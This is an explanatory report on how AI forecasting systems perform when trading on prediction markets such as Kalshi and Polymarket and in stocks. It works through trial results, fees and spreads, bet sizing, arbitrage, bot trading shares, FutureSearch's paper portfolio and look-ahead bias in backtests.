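| Yang and colleagues | Simulated, $1 per market | 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025 | Quoted prices | −5.7% for GPT-5, the best of five models highlighted |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | Real, $10,000 per model | January 12 to March 9, 2026; 2,916 trades | All | −16.0% to −30.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polymarket | Real | February 9 to March 9, 2026; 481 trades | All | −2.7% to 0% |
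| Arora and Malpani | Simulated | Four Kalshi episodes | Fees | −2.77% for GPT-4.1 nano |
| Gu and colleagues, simulation | Simulated | 94,453 forecasts by 18 models | Gap between buying and selling prices | +38.9% for the best model; most lost |
| Gu and colleagues, live trial | Real, $200 | 26 days in April and May 2026; 236 orders | All | +80.3% |

In Prophet Arena, GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market but still lost money. Its Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, while its bets returned 94.3 cents on the dollar. The rules made each model bet $1 on every market, on whichever side looked cheaper given its forecast, even when the forecast almost matched the price. Such bets tend to lose money because the prices of "yes" and "no" usually add up to slightly more than a dollar. A hypothetical bettor who used the market's own probabilities got back 89.9 cents on the dollar.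 GPT-5's forecasts seem to have reduced the loss, but the margins of error overlap.

Zhang and colleagues' models could decline to bet, but they all lost money on Kalshi, and the best, GLM-4.7, lost 16%. They could trade every 15 to 45 minutes, but only on a fixed list of 29 series of markets. Weather markets made up 71–97% of the positions each model held until they settled, so this was largely a test of weather forecasting. The models also closed many positions early, which loses money when a contract that costs 50 cents can be sold back for only 48.

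On Polymarket, where the same models could choose from the whole exchange, they lost an average of only 1.1% in a month. Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over that month, but this doesn't match the account balances they report, which imply a loss of about 12% from February 14 to March 9. Even at 12%, the gap between the exchanges is large. The models may have been good at picking markets, or they may just have bet less. Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades, had the best result on Polymarket, at 0%.

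Another model, Grok 4.20, won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket but still lost 1.85%. A trader can easily get a high win rate by buying contracts that are likely to pay out, but one who pays 90 cents for each contract has to win more than 90% of the time to profit.

All six models used a standard prompt and simple tools, and newer models have since replaced them, so their losses are poor evidence about what a specialist system could do by the end of 2026.

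### Better models and better bets

Newer models did better in Gu and colleagues' simulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 38.9%, Claude Fable 5 29.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.7%. All three forecast slightly more accurately than the market, by 0.003 to 0.008 Brier points. One version of GPT-5.5 returned 16.8% even though it was less accurate than the market, which is possible under Gu and colleagues' formula.

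The results depended heavily on how the bets were sized. These returns come from betting more when the forecast was further from the price, as in the formula. Gu and colleagues also tried the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that assumes the forecaster's probabilities are correct. Judging by their figures, it wiped out four of the five leading entries they list and gave very uncertain results for the fifth. The rule suits language models badly if they are overconfident, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of 300 Kalshi questions found that they were.

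Simulated profits may overstate what these models would earn in real trading. The three leaders were the best of 18 models, so some of their success is probably luck. The simulation also assumed that a bet never moves the price, which is reasonable for a few dollars but unrealistic for a few thousand. *OpenMarket* (2026) notes that simulations often assume trades happen halfway between the buying and selling prices, a price real traders often can't get. It also describes a statistical model that seemed to beat the Polymarket price when tested on data that included its own training data, but did slightly worse than the price on new data.

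The live trial avoided these problems but started with only $200. A Gemini 3 agent turned that into $360.67 on Kalshi after paying $26.31 in fees. The return was 80.3%, but it would have been 24.2% without the three best and three worst trades, so those six trades produced more than two-thirds of the profit. Gu and colleagues present the trial as a check that their method can make money after real trading costs, and say it was too small to show that the profit was reliable.

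A convincing trial would have to be much larger. Suppose a bot buys contracts at 50 cents that are really worth 53. That is a good edge, but because each bet wins or loses about 50 cents, the bot would need about 1,100 independent bets before its average profit was two standard errors above zero. The Gemini agent traded in 129 markets. A live comparison of another system, AIA Forecaster, with market prices covered 64 markets, which was too few to show whether either was more accurate, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

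### Traders can choose their markets

Benchmarks may understate how well an AI forecaster could trade, because they require answers to nearly every question, while a trader can choose which ones to bet on. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer at least 95% of the questions and fills in 50% for any they miss. About half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where there is little left to win.

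Suppose a bot answers 100 questions. On 90 of them, the price is exactly right and the bot is 5 points off. On the other 10, the bot is exactly right and the price is 10 points off. The bot's average Brier score is slightly worse than the market's, by about 0.001. But if the bot trades only when it disagrees with the price by more than 8 points, it trades on just those 10 questions and makes an average of 10 cents per contract before costs.

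Gu and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 were within 15 points of the market price about four-fifths of the time, but that these models' bets won less often as the gap between forecast and price grew. A large gap was often a sign that the model had made a mistake. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus won at a fairly steady rate however large the gap was, and they made money in the simulation.

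A bot's chances of beating the market may depend on which markets it trades and when. In *The Copier Line*, forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, although the average forecaster still had no proven advantage there. Yang and colleagues found that several leading models were more accurate than the market long before an event but less accurate in the last few hours, when traders reacted faster to news. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that choosing markets carefully, sizing bets and limiting risk improved the results of a replay without changing the forecasts, but its sample was small.

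Market prices may be easiest to beat where few people trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested statistical models based on polls, which are much simpler than AI forecasters, against Kalshi's prices in the 2024 US elections. No model made a profit on the presidential contests, where people had traded more than $200 million, and returns on the Senate races were within a few cents of zero. One model clearly beat the market in House districts. Those contracts were only six days old and accounted for less than 0.1% of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts, so even a large edge would have earned a trader very little.

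## How does an AI forecaster trade, and could AI come to dominate prediction markets?

Automated accounts already place most of the trades on Polymarket, but many of them just react to price changes within seconds, or buy combinations of contracts that are sure to pay more than they cost, without forecasting anything. An AI forecaster works more slowly and relies on its probabilities being right. Whether AI "dominates" therefore depends on which programs count as AI, and on whether dominating means making most trades, taking most profits or setting the prices.

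### From a question to a trade

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether a country's parliament will pass a budget by December 31. A trading bot finds it by scanning the listings through an API, which lets a program see prices and place orders without using the website. The bot can't research every contract it finds, since the data in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cover 764,000 events on Polymarket alone. A well-designed bot starts with a quick filter that drops contracts that hardly anybody trades, that settle years from now, or that already cost close to nothing or close to a dollar.

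Next it has to read the rules, because they determine which side wins and don't always match the headline question. For example, "passing" a budget might mean a vote in parliament or a president's signature. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) mentions a market on the 2024 world blitz chess championship. The championship ended with two winners, but Polymarket's system could accept only one. When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and large holders can sway the vote. Alexander warns that some traders exploit rules that differ from the common-sense meaning of a question.

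A trading bot has to forecast how the exchange will settle a contract as well as the event itself. If a budget has a 50% chance of passing and, if it passes, an 8% chance of not counting under the rules, a contract that pays $1 for passage is worth 46 cents, not 50.

The AI forecaster then researches the question. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system about the common cold, it deployed three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes. It answered after five minutes, with 212 sources, and the forecast cost $8.

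The bot compares its estimate with the order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. A trader can accept an existing offer, as a "taker", or post a new one and wait, as a "maker". After buying, the bot keeps following the news, revises its forecast, and either sells the contract or holds it until the exchange settles it.

### What a six-cent edge is worth

If the budget contract is trading at 40 cents and the AI estimates a 46% probability, the expected profit is 6 cents per contract before costs.

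Kalshi charges takers a fee that depends on the price:

Fee per contract = 0.07 × P × (1 − P)

P is the price in dollars, so the fee at 40 cents is 0.07 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 1.68 cents. InGame (2026), which compared the main American exchanges at the end of August, reports that makers on Kalshi pay a quarter of this. Polymarket's American exchange uses 0.05 instead of 0.07 and charges makers nothing. An older Kalshi filing, *Trading Fees*, gives the same formula for takers but rounds up the total fee for each order, which makes very small orders relatively expensive.

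The spread is a further cost. InGame puts it at 1–2 cents in busy markets and 5–10 cents or more in thin ones. If 40 cents is the midpoint of a two-cent spread, the bot has to pay 41 cents to buy immediately. These are the results on Kalshi if the bot holds the contract to the end:

| How the bot buys | Total cost | Expected profit if the true chance is 46% | Expected profit if the true chance is 41% |
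|---|---|---|---|
| At 40 cents, ignoring all costs | 40.00 cents | +6.00 cents | +1.00 cent |
| At 40 cents, with the fee | 41.68 cents | +4.32 cents | −0.68 cents |
| At 41 cents, with the fee (two-cent spread) | 42.69 cents | +3.31 cents | −1.69 cents |
| At 45 cents, with the fee (ten-cent spread) | 46.73 cents | −0.73 cents | −5.73 cents |
| By posting its own offer at 40 cents | 40.42 cents | +5.58 cents | +0.58 cents |

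If the true chance is 41%, the AI is right that the contract is underpriced, but a trader who buys at the asking price still loses money on average. In a thin market, the AI loses money even if its forecast is perfect.

Posting an offer is less attractive than it looks, because the offer stands until somebody accepts it, and people are most eager to sell to the bot when they have just heard bad news about the budget. If the news is good, nobody will sell at 40 cents, and the bot misses its profit. As a result, the contracts a maker gets are worth less on average than the ones it hoped to get, a problem traders call adverse selection.

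Costs also affect when to sell. Suppose the bot's estimate later falls to 38%, and the best buyer is offering 39 cents. Selling would bring in only 37.3 cents after the fee. Kalshi charges nothing at settlement, so holding the contract is worth 38 cents by the bot's estimate, and the bot should keep it.

The bot also has to decide how much to bet. The Kelly criterion, which did badly in Gu and colleagues' simulation, aims to make a trader's funds grow as fast as possible over many bets. For a contract that costs c and pays $1 with probability p:

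Kelly fraction = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

With a price of 40 cents and an estimate of 46%, this is 0.06 ÷ 0.60, so the bot bets 10% of its funds. A bot with $1,000 would buy 250 contracts for $100, then gain $150 if the budget passes or lose the $100 if it doesn't. Including the fee and the two-cent spread raises c to 42.69 cents and cuts the bet to 5.8% of funds. With a correct estimate of 41%, the bot would bet nothing.

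A small error in the forecast can make the bet much too large. If the true chance is 43%, the contract is still worth slightly more than it costs, but the right bet is about 0.5% of funds. A bot that kept staking 5.8% on such contracts would make a small profit on the average bet, but its funds would probably shrink in the long run because such a small edge would not make up for its losing streaks. Many traders therefore bet half the Kelly amount or less.

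A bot with plenty of money is also limited by how many contracts are for sale at a worthwhile price. Suppose the order book has 200 contracts for sale at 41 cents, 500 at 43 cents, and the rest at 46 cents or more. Only the first 700 are worth buying. They cost $297 plus $12 in fees, and the expected profit after fees is $13. If the research cost $8, the expected profit falls to $5.

### Bots that don't need an opinion

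An arbitrage bot makes money without forecasting the event. Suppose three parties could win an election, and contracts on them cost 45, 30 and 20 cents. One of each costs 95 cents, and exactly one will pay $1, so the buyer makes 5 cents before fees whoever wins. If the three prices add up to more than a dollar, the bot can profit by buying a "no" contract on each party instead. The main risk is that a price moves before the bot has bought the whole set.

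Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025, when the exchange charged no trading fees. Ten accounts made about $8.2 million of this, and the most successful account made $2 million in 4,049 transactions. The biggest players traded so often that they looked like bots.

Language models should be most useful for finding contracts that are linked by meaning, such as one on who wins a state and another on the margin of victory. Saguillo and colleagues used a fairly small DeepSeek model to search 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections for such links. It flagged 1,576 pairs, of which only 13 survived the researchers' checks. Traders had made about $95,000 from these, or 0.2% of the total. A current model would make fewer mistakes and might find more links, but there does not seem to have been much money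 in them.

The $39.6 million probably far overstates riskless profit. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter rules to the same twelve months and found $291,424, less than 1% as much. Saguillo and colleagues had grouped purchases that an account made within about an hour, so someone who bought "yes" at 40 cents, waited half an hour for the price to move and then bought "no" at 50 cents would count as an arbitrageur, despite the risk they took while waiting.

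Gebele and colleagues counted only two strategies. In one, the trader bought a complete set of contracts within ten minutes. In the other, the trader bought "no" contracts and, within about ten seconds, used a Polymarket tool that converts them into cash and other contracts before the event. They may have missed some arbitrage, so the true figure could be well above theirs. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets (2026)* warns that counting the same mispricing every time it appears in the data inflates the total.

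Competition seems to have reduced these profits. Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit from using the conversion tool was about $1 until July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. In order books from this spring, they found 2,098 mispricings that a trader could exploit only by locking up money until the event, and 36 that the tool could have turned into cash at once, apparently because bots had already removed most of these easier ones.

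A third business is market making, in which a firm offers, for example, to buy at 39 cents and sell at 41, earning two cents whenever it does both. Professional trading firms do this in most financial markets, but by June 2026 only a few, including Jump Trading and Susquehanna, were trying it in prediction markets, according to *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026). Most were holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal doubts. In 2024, Kalshi had started a program that required participating firms to keep offers open in certain contracts at certain hours (Kalshi, *Initial Market Maker Program*).

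Market makers may depend on forecasts more than this description suggests. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined 738,393 trades from about a day of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin markets, in which people bet on whether the price will rise or fall. The regular market makers made $45,300. Holding contracts that turned out to win brought in 91.4% of that profit, and buying and selling before the end brought in the rest. This is one day of one unusual market, but the study reports a similar pattern across Polymarket. An AI forecaster could try to profit the same way by offering to buy below its own estimate and sell above it.

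### The $35 that became $2 million

One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a claim Alexander links to Preseen. That would be a gain of about 57,000-fold, which Alexander loosely calls 100,000-fold, and would mean doubling the money about every two weeks.

The arithmetic could work. A bot that always bet the Kelly amount on bets as good as the one on the budget (an edge of 3.31 cents after costs) would typically need to make about 4,900 of them, one after another, or 23 a day. But at $8 per forecast, the research would have cost $39,000. Either the system used much cheaper forecasts or the $35 excludes the cost of running the AI.

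The later bets are harder to explain than the early ones because, by the end, the bot in this example would be staking about $115,000 at a time. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports that Kalshi's contracts on 24 House races in 2024 attracted less than $250,000 in total. The founder's bot would have needed either much busier markets or many small bets at once.

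Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. A gambler with no edge who starts with $35 has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million before going broke, and fees make the chance even smaller. But a bot with a modest edge could have bet recklessly and been lucky. Since people whose bots lost their $35 don't tell such stories, this one is weak evidence of what a bot usually earns, even if it is true.

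Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again over the next seven months. The founder said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited and his AI had already taken it. He added that people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him for what was left. A second founder told Alexander that his company had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by about 25%. That claim is also unconfirmed but much easier to believe.

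### Who makes the trades?

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can look for accounts that behave like machines. In *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), the data company Bitquery looked for them in trading from September 2025 to August 2026. It counted an account as machine-run if, in some month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 12,685 of 2.3 million accounts met this test, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the total value traded.

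In August 2026, 49% of the money traded was in trades with a machine on at least one side, up from about a quarter a year earlier. One account, swisstony, made 5.7 million trades in 188,072 markets and paid $6.2 million in fees. The Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user made 46 trades, averaging $6.50 each, during six weeks in May and June.

Bitquery sells blockchain data and used AI tools to write its article, but it explains its method in detail, and its test is strict enough that it probably misses many bots. The most informative part of its analysis sorts the trades by how soon the market would settle:

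| Time left before the market settles | Money traded | Share traded by machine-run accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | $5.1 billion | 55.3% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | $1.4 billion | 31.1% |
| An hour to a day | $16.2 billion | 26.1% |
| A day to a week | $3.5 billion | 19.3% |
| More than a week | $3.9 billion | 16.2% |

An AI forecaster that needs five minutes for research is useless in a market that lasts five minutes. The bots are strongest where speed matters most, and weakest on the slower questions that AI forecasters are designed to answer. But these figures don't show how much AI forecasters trade. A blockchain doesn't record whether an order came from a language model, and Bitquery's test would count a system as a person if it researched carefully and traded only a few times a day.

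Much less is known about Kalshi, which is now far bigger. Traders exchanged $19.46 billion of contracts in one week in late September, 80.5% of it on Kalshi, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (2026) puts Kalshi's third-quarter volume at about $142 billion, including about $68 billion involving parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen. Eclibra's *PredictPro* (2026), another article by an AI agent, puts Kalshi's volume for most of October at about $65 billion, which is roughly consistent with the weekly figure from September.

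Sports account for much of this money. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes the doubling mainly to a surge in sports trading. Total volume therefore overstates how much money is available to a system that is best at politics or economics. Some of the volume may not be real trading. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Columbia University had found signs that 14% of Polymarket's accounts engaged in wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or their associates to make a market look active.

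The best public evidence on Kalshi's traders comes from its 2024 election markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives* reports that people with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume. The data cover 33 days, so these traders averaged more than 150 trades a day. Many of them probably used software, but heavy trading does not prove it, because one large order can show up as many small trades.

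### Who makes the money?

Bots have profited as a group, though most of them lose money. In April 2026, Bloomberg journalists Silverman, Popper and Patino analyzed every Polymarket account active since the beginning of 2025. Their article, *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, reports that the accounts they classified as bots made $131 million in total. Most of it went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000.

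Joshua Della Vedova, a finance researcher at the University of San Diego, classified an account as a bot if it averaged 50 trades on the days it was active or made 1,000 trades in all. Some of these "bots" were probably people, since a hobbyist trading at twice the pace of Pew's typical user would pass 1,000 trades in that time.

Automated traders have profited by getting better prices rather than by making better predictions. They picked the right side 49.9% of the time and still made $133 million, according to a passage from Della Vedova's study quoted in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* Someone who buys a winning contract at 50 cents makes 50 cents, while someone who waits until the outcome is nearly certain and pays 85 cents makes 15. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, reports a compatible result from 588 million Polymarket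 trades. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, and the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits.

More recently, bots may have stopped making money. Bitquery looked at markets that opened and settled between August 11 and 19, 2026, and found that machine-run accounts lost $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after them. Of these accounts, 34% finished ahead, compared with 38% of all others. Nine days of short-lived markets are not enough to show a trend, and Bitquery's definition of a bot differs from Bloomberg's. But lower profits would not be surprising, because Polymarket introduced fees on most of its markets in 2026 and more bots now compete to exploit the same mistakes.

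None of these studies isolates AI forecasters. Most language models lost money in researchers' trials, which suggests that AI forecasters have not taken a large share of the profits so far, unless a few private systems are doing much better than the public ones.

### Who sets the prices?

A small group of traders can set a price without making most of the trades. In the budget example, a bot that estimates a contract is worth 46 cents spends $309 to buy every contract on sale for less, which leaves the cheapest remaining offer at 46 cents. If the bot keeps buying below that price and selling above it, the price will stay near 46 cents until a trader with more money bets against it.

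Frequent traders dominated Kalshi's 2024 election markets, though not necessarily because of AI. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives* concludes that they set the prices. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, but the market still favored Donald Trump.

To find out whether AI forecasters have this power, a researcher would have to identify their accounts and check whether prices move toward their forecasts and stay there. Nobody seems to have published such a study. AI forecasters would most likely gain this power first in small, slow markets, because a few hundred dollars can move the price there and few professionals pay attention.

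### What could spread AI trading, and what could hold it back

Cheap research is the strongest reason to expect AI forecasters to trade more. Alexander points out that a person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to analyze it, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. At $8 per forecast and 3.31 cents of profit per contract, a bot has to buy 242 contracts, for about $103, to recover the cost of its research. If the forecast cost 80 cents, the bot would need to buy only about $10 worth. As AI gets cheaper, it would become worthwhile to trade in markets that are now too small.

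But more trading in small markets does not mean large profits. Baird-Remba (2026) found in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* that trades in contracts on financial events had an outsize effect on the price. The largest markets can absorb larger trades, but more people watch them. On Polymarket, the top 1% of events account for 64% of the volume, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*.

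Better forecasting also can't protect a bot from traders who already know the outcome. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found signs of insider trading, especially in markets on military action. According to a summary in the group's later *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, more than half of the large bets on unlikely military events succeeded. These were bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less, so no more than about 35% of them should have won if the prices were fair. An AI that correctly concludes from public sources that a strike is unlikely can still lose money by selling to an insider who knows the date.

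Some automated accounts get around this problem by copying the bets of likely insiders. This takes fast software and skill at spotting suspicious accounts, but no ability to forecast wars.

Competition from other bots may limit profits more than anything else. If five AI forecasters all put the budget's chances at 46%, the fastest one buys the contracts at 41 and 43 cents. Its trades set the market price and earn it about $5, while the other four lose what they spent on research. AI forecasters could come to set prices across thousands of small markets in this way, while most of the profits still go to faster bots, market makers and insiders.

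## Do AI forecasters already affect stock and bond trading?

A few investors already use AI forecasters, but the companies that build them have offered little evidence that the systems move stock or bond prices. FutureSearch has the most detailed public record of an AI forecaster picking stocks, but its portfolio exists only on paper, so it can't affect prices.

### What counts as an AI forecaster in finance

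Computers have traded stocks for decades, mostly by following fixed rules or statistical patterns in past prices. *Profitability of Machine Learning Models in Forecasting the S&P 500 Index* used fifteen machine-learning models to predict the next day's movement of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Before trading costs, the best models earned up to 24% a year more than their risk would explain in 1970–1987, but only 9% in 1988–2024. For a strategy that trades every day, 9% a year is about 3.6 cents per trading day on every $100, so costs of four cents a day would turn the profit into a loss.

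Traders also use language models to read news and company filings and judge whether they are good or bad for a share price. A model can be useful for this without predicting any event, because it reads faster than people do.

An AI forecaster might predict a company's revenue or give an 80% chance that a regulator will approve a merger. A person or another program then has to work out what the forecast means for the share price.

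Older results for "AI funds" are weak evidence about AI forecasters. Alpha Architect (2024) cites an index of AI hedge funds that returned 115% between January 2011 and January 2020, before ChatGPT existed, while the S&P 500 returned 210%. Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* describes a study of funds that used machine learning to pick stocks. In 25 of 26 months, their performance was statistically indistinguishable from the market's. They beat funds run by people, but only because they traded less and so had lower costs.

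### From a merger forecast to a trade

Suppose a company has agreed to a takeover at $50 a share in cash, but a regulator might block it. The shares cost $47 and would probably fall to $40 if the deal collapsed. A simple formula gives the market's probability that the deal will go through:

Implied probability = (current price − price if blocked) ÷ (offer price − price if blocked)

The $47 share price implies a 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, chance that the regulator will approve the deal. If an AI forecaster estimates 80%, the shares are worth 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $40 = $48 by that estimate, $1 more than their price. A trader who buys one share will gain $3 if the regulator approves the deal and lose $7 if it doesn't.

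Interest may account for nearly all of that dollar. If the decision is six months away and cash earns 4% a year, $47 in the bank would grow to $47.94, leaving an edge of six cents. In that case, the market's estimate was close to 80%, and the formula gave a different figure because it ignores interest.

The $40 is also a guess. If the shares would fall to $35 instead, they are worth $47 at the AI's probability, and the trader has no edge even before interest. The trader needs to forecast well both the regulator's decision and the share price if the regulator blocks the deal. The second is a conditional forecast, and these have been harder for AI systems than ordinary forecasts.

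Bonds can leave even less room for profit. Suppose market prices imply an 80% chance of a quarter-point rate cut and an AI's forecast is 90%. The AI's expected interest rate is then 0.025 percentage points lower than the market's. Even if that difference lasted two years, it would be worth only about five cents on a $100 two-year bond.

Betting directly on a Federal Reserve decision is simpler. FutureSearch (2026), which publishes its trades, gave an 8% chance that the Fed would raise rates by a quarter point at its July 2026 meeting, when a contract cost about 6 cents. Its simulated account bought 20,231 contracts for $1,250, with an expected profit of $368 before fees if the 8% estimate was right. The Fed did not make that increase, and the account lost all $1,250. The loss is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, since the system gave the bet a 92% chance of losing. FutureSearch's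 public results cover prediction markets and stocks, but not bonds.

### FutureSearch's claim to beat the stock market

In his July essay, Alexander mentioned a founder whose company was beating the stock market by 25% with a "market-neutral" portfolio, and he identified FutureSearch as a company that claims to beat the market. An investor with a market-neutral portfolio buys some stocks and sells others short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. If the two sides balance, the portfolio's results don't depend on whether the overall market rises or falls.

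On August 5, 2025, FutureSearch's AI predicted the revenue, profit margin and shareholder payouts of each company in the S&P 500 through 2035, and used the predictions to estimate what each was worth. FutureSearch then built a paper portfolio that bought the most undervalued company in each industry and shorted the bottom half. The portfolio had 51 purchases and 231 short positions, with equal amounts of money on the two sides. According to FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, the analysis cost at least $10,000 and would have taken human analysts at least 1,000 hours.

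FutureSearch reports these results as of August 10, 2026:

| | FutureSearch's paper portfolio | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| Volatility (how much returns vary, per year) | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Beta (sensitivity to the market) | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The portfolio beat the index by 4 percentage points, not 25, and its return relative to its volatility was slightly lower than the index's. The founder may have meant the portfolio's whole return, or its results on an earlier date.

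It was also not market-neutral, because the stocks it bought were more sensitive to the market than the ones it shorted. Its beta of 0.51 means it tended to move about half as much as the market, which helped in a year when the market rose by almost a quarter.

The fairest measure of skill here is alpha, the return not explained by the portfolio's exposure to the market. FutureSearch reported an alpha of 21% a year in May 2026 and 10.9% in August. The Sharpe ratio fell from 3.1 to 1.45 over the same period, so the portfolio looked much more impressive around the time of Alexander's conference than later.

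Luck could easily produce an alpha of 10.9%. On FutureSearch's figures, the portfolio's non-market volatility was about 12.8% a year. A portfolio with that much non-market volatility and no skill would do at least as well in about one year in five. An alpha that stayed at 10.9% would take more than five years to reach two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

All of the alpha came from the 51 purchases. The short positions had an alpha of −2.9%, so the AI showed no ability to find overvalued companies.

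Some of the AI's valuations are hard to believe. It valued the chemical company Albemarle at nearly eight times its market price, and more than 40 other companies at over twice theirs. It valued Ford at almost four times its price, but the portfolio still held a short position in Ford, because companies were compared only within their industry and General Motors was even cheaper relative to the AI's valuation. The AI may be better at ranking companies than at valuing them, and the portfolio depends only on the ranking. But the forecasts run to 2035, so a year of share prices is a poor test of whether they are right.

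FutureSearch made the forecasts in advance and sold them to the public under the name Stockfisher between August 8 and September 2, 2025, so its customers could check that nobody changed them afterward. This makes them much better evidence than a test on old data. Outsiders can less easily check when FutureSearch chose its rule for turning the forecasts into a portfolio. Buying three companies per industry instead of one would have given a different return, and a firm that tried several rules afterward could publish the best result.

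The results leave out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares, but including them would probably not change the results much, since the portfolio hardly trades. FutureSearch has stopped actively updating Stockfisher, which is a little surprising if it does beat the market.

### The same company on prediction markets

The founder told Alexander that his company had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. By August 11, FutureSearch's simulated Kalshi account had gained 49.8% since February, but its simulated Polymarket account had lost 19.6% since April. A real account, which started trading on Kalshi in June with $100,000, was up 5.9%, though none of its 70 open bets had settled.

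The two simulated accounts started with $200,000 between them and made about $30,200, of which $26,609 came from a single bet. FutureSearch's AI gave Chong Won-oh an 87% chance of winning the Seoul mayoral election, slightly less than the market's 90%, so the simulation bought contracts against him at 10 cents each, and he lost. The bet was reasonable, since each contract was worth 13 cents by the AI's estimate, but without it the two accounts would have made less than 2%.

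### The bot that won Market Pulse

Contests run by somebody else are less open to this kind of doubt. Metaculus runs a finance contest called Market Pulse, which *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* lists as a $7,500 competition open to bots. Alexander reported in July that Preseen's bot had recently won it, ahead of every human. He took this as a sign that AI may have a special advantage in finance, where data is plentiful and problems are well defined. His best guess was that bots were very slightly better than top humans in finance and very slightly worse at everything else.

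The standings for the next contest, in the third quarter of 2026, do not support him. A person known as MarcosO leads with 1,457 points, and FutureSearch's bot has 1,363, more than any human except MarcosO (standings reproduced in FutureSearch, 2026). Only people can win prizes, so bot makers compete for publicity.

Like the Cup, Market Pulse doesn't show whether a bot could make money, because Metaculus scores entrants against each other rather than against market prices.

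### Which financial firms use AI forecasters?

The hedge fund Bridgewater is the clearest case. Its research lab built AIA Forecaster. The system's live test on 64 prediction markets was too small to show whether it was more accurate than the market price. Alexander says that Bridgewater also keeps trying to hire human superforecasters. The firm takes forecasting seriously, but this doesn't show how much money, if any, it invests based on an AI's probabilities.

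The evidence for other firms is weaker. Alexander wonders why the trading firm Jane Street needs so much computing power that it is building a data center. Ordinary algorithmic trading could explain this. FutureSearch's post on stocks says that its writer knows several superforecasters who have worked at hedge funds, but that they mostly trade on Polymarket, which is tiny compared with the stock market.

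The funds' silence is weak evidence that they don't use these systems. A fund with a profitable AI forecaster has good reason to keep it secret, because competitors would copy it and the profits would shrink. Startups have an incentive to publicize their results, so startups that had a good year are probably overrepresented in the public record compared with funds that have a good system.

### When the AI already knows the answer

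Most studies of AI and the stock market use backtesting, which means running a system on past data to see how it would have done, instead of waiting for real results. FutureSearch says backtesting is central to how it develops its forecasters. The method is risky with a language model because its training data may include the outcome, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias.

A backtest can show a large imaginary profit even if the model has memorized only a small share of past price moves. Suppose a model cannot predict whether a stock will rise or fall tomorrow, but has memorized what happened on one day in ten. It will be right 55% of the time in the backtest. If the stock moves 2% a day, the model gains an average of 0.2% a day, which turns $100 into about $165 over 250 trading days. On days after its training ended, the same model would be right half the time and make nothing. Trading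 costs of 0.05% a day would reduce the $100 to about $88 over another 250 days.

Parastoo Mousavi, who teaches quantitative finance at Bayes Business School in London, and her colleagues built a model to predict how much S&P 500 stocks would return above a risk-free investment in each year since 2020. Mousavi reports in *Slimmed down AI models are best at forecasting market trends* that the model was more accurate than a forecast based on the historical average. But a language model trained on text from those years could have learned how the market did, and a smaller forecasting error does not guarantee a profit after costs.

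A model can also find the answer while researching a question if a search returns a page written or updated after the event. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster had an average Brier score of 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. Its lead is so small that it would disappear if leaks had given away the answers to about 3% of the questions. Leaks in 1.65% of search results could easily affect that many questions, because a forecaster reads many results for each one.

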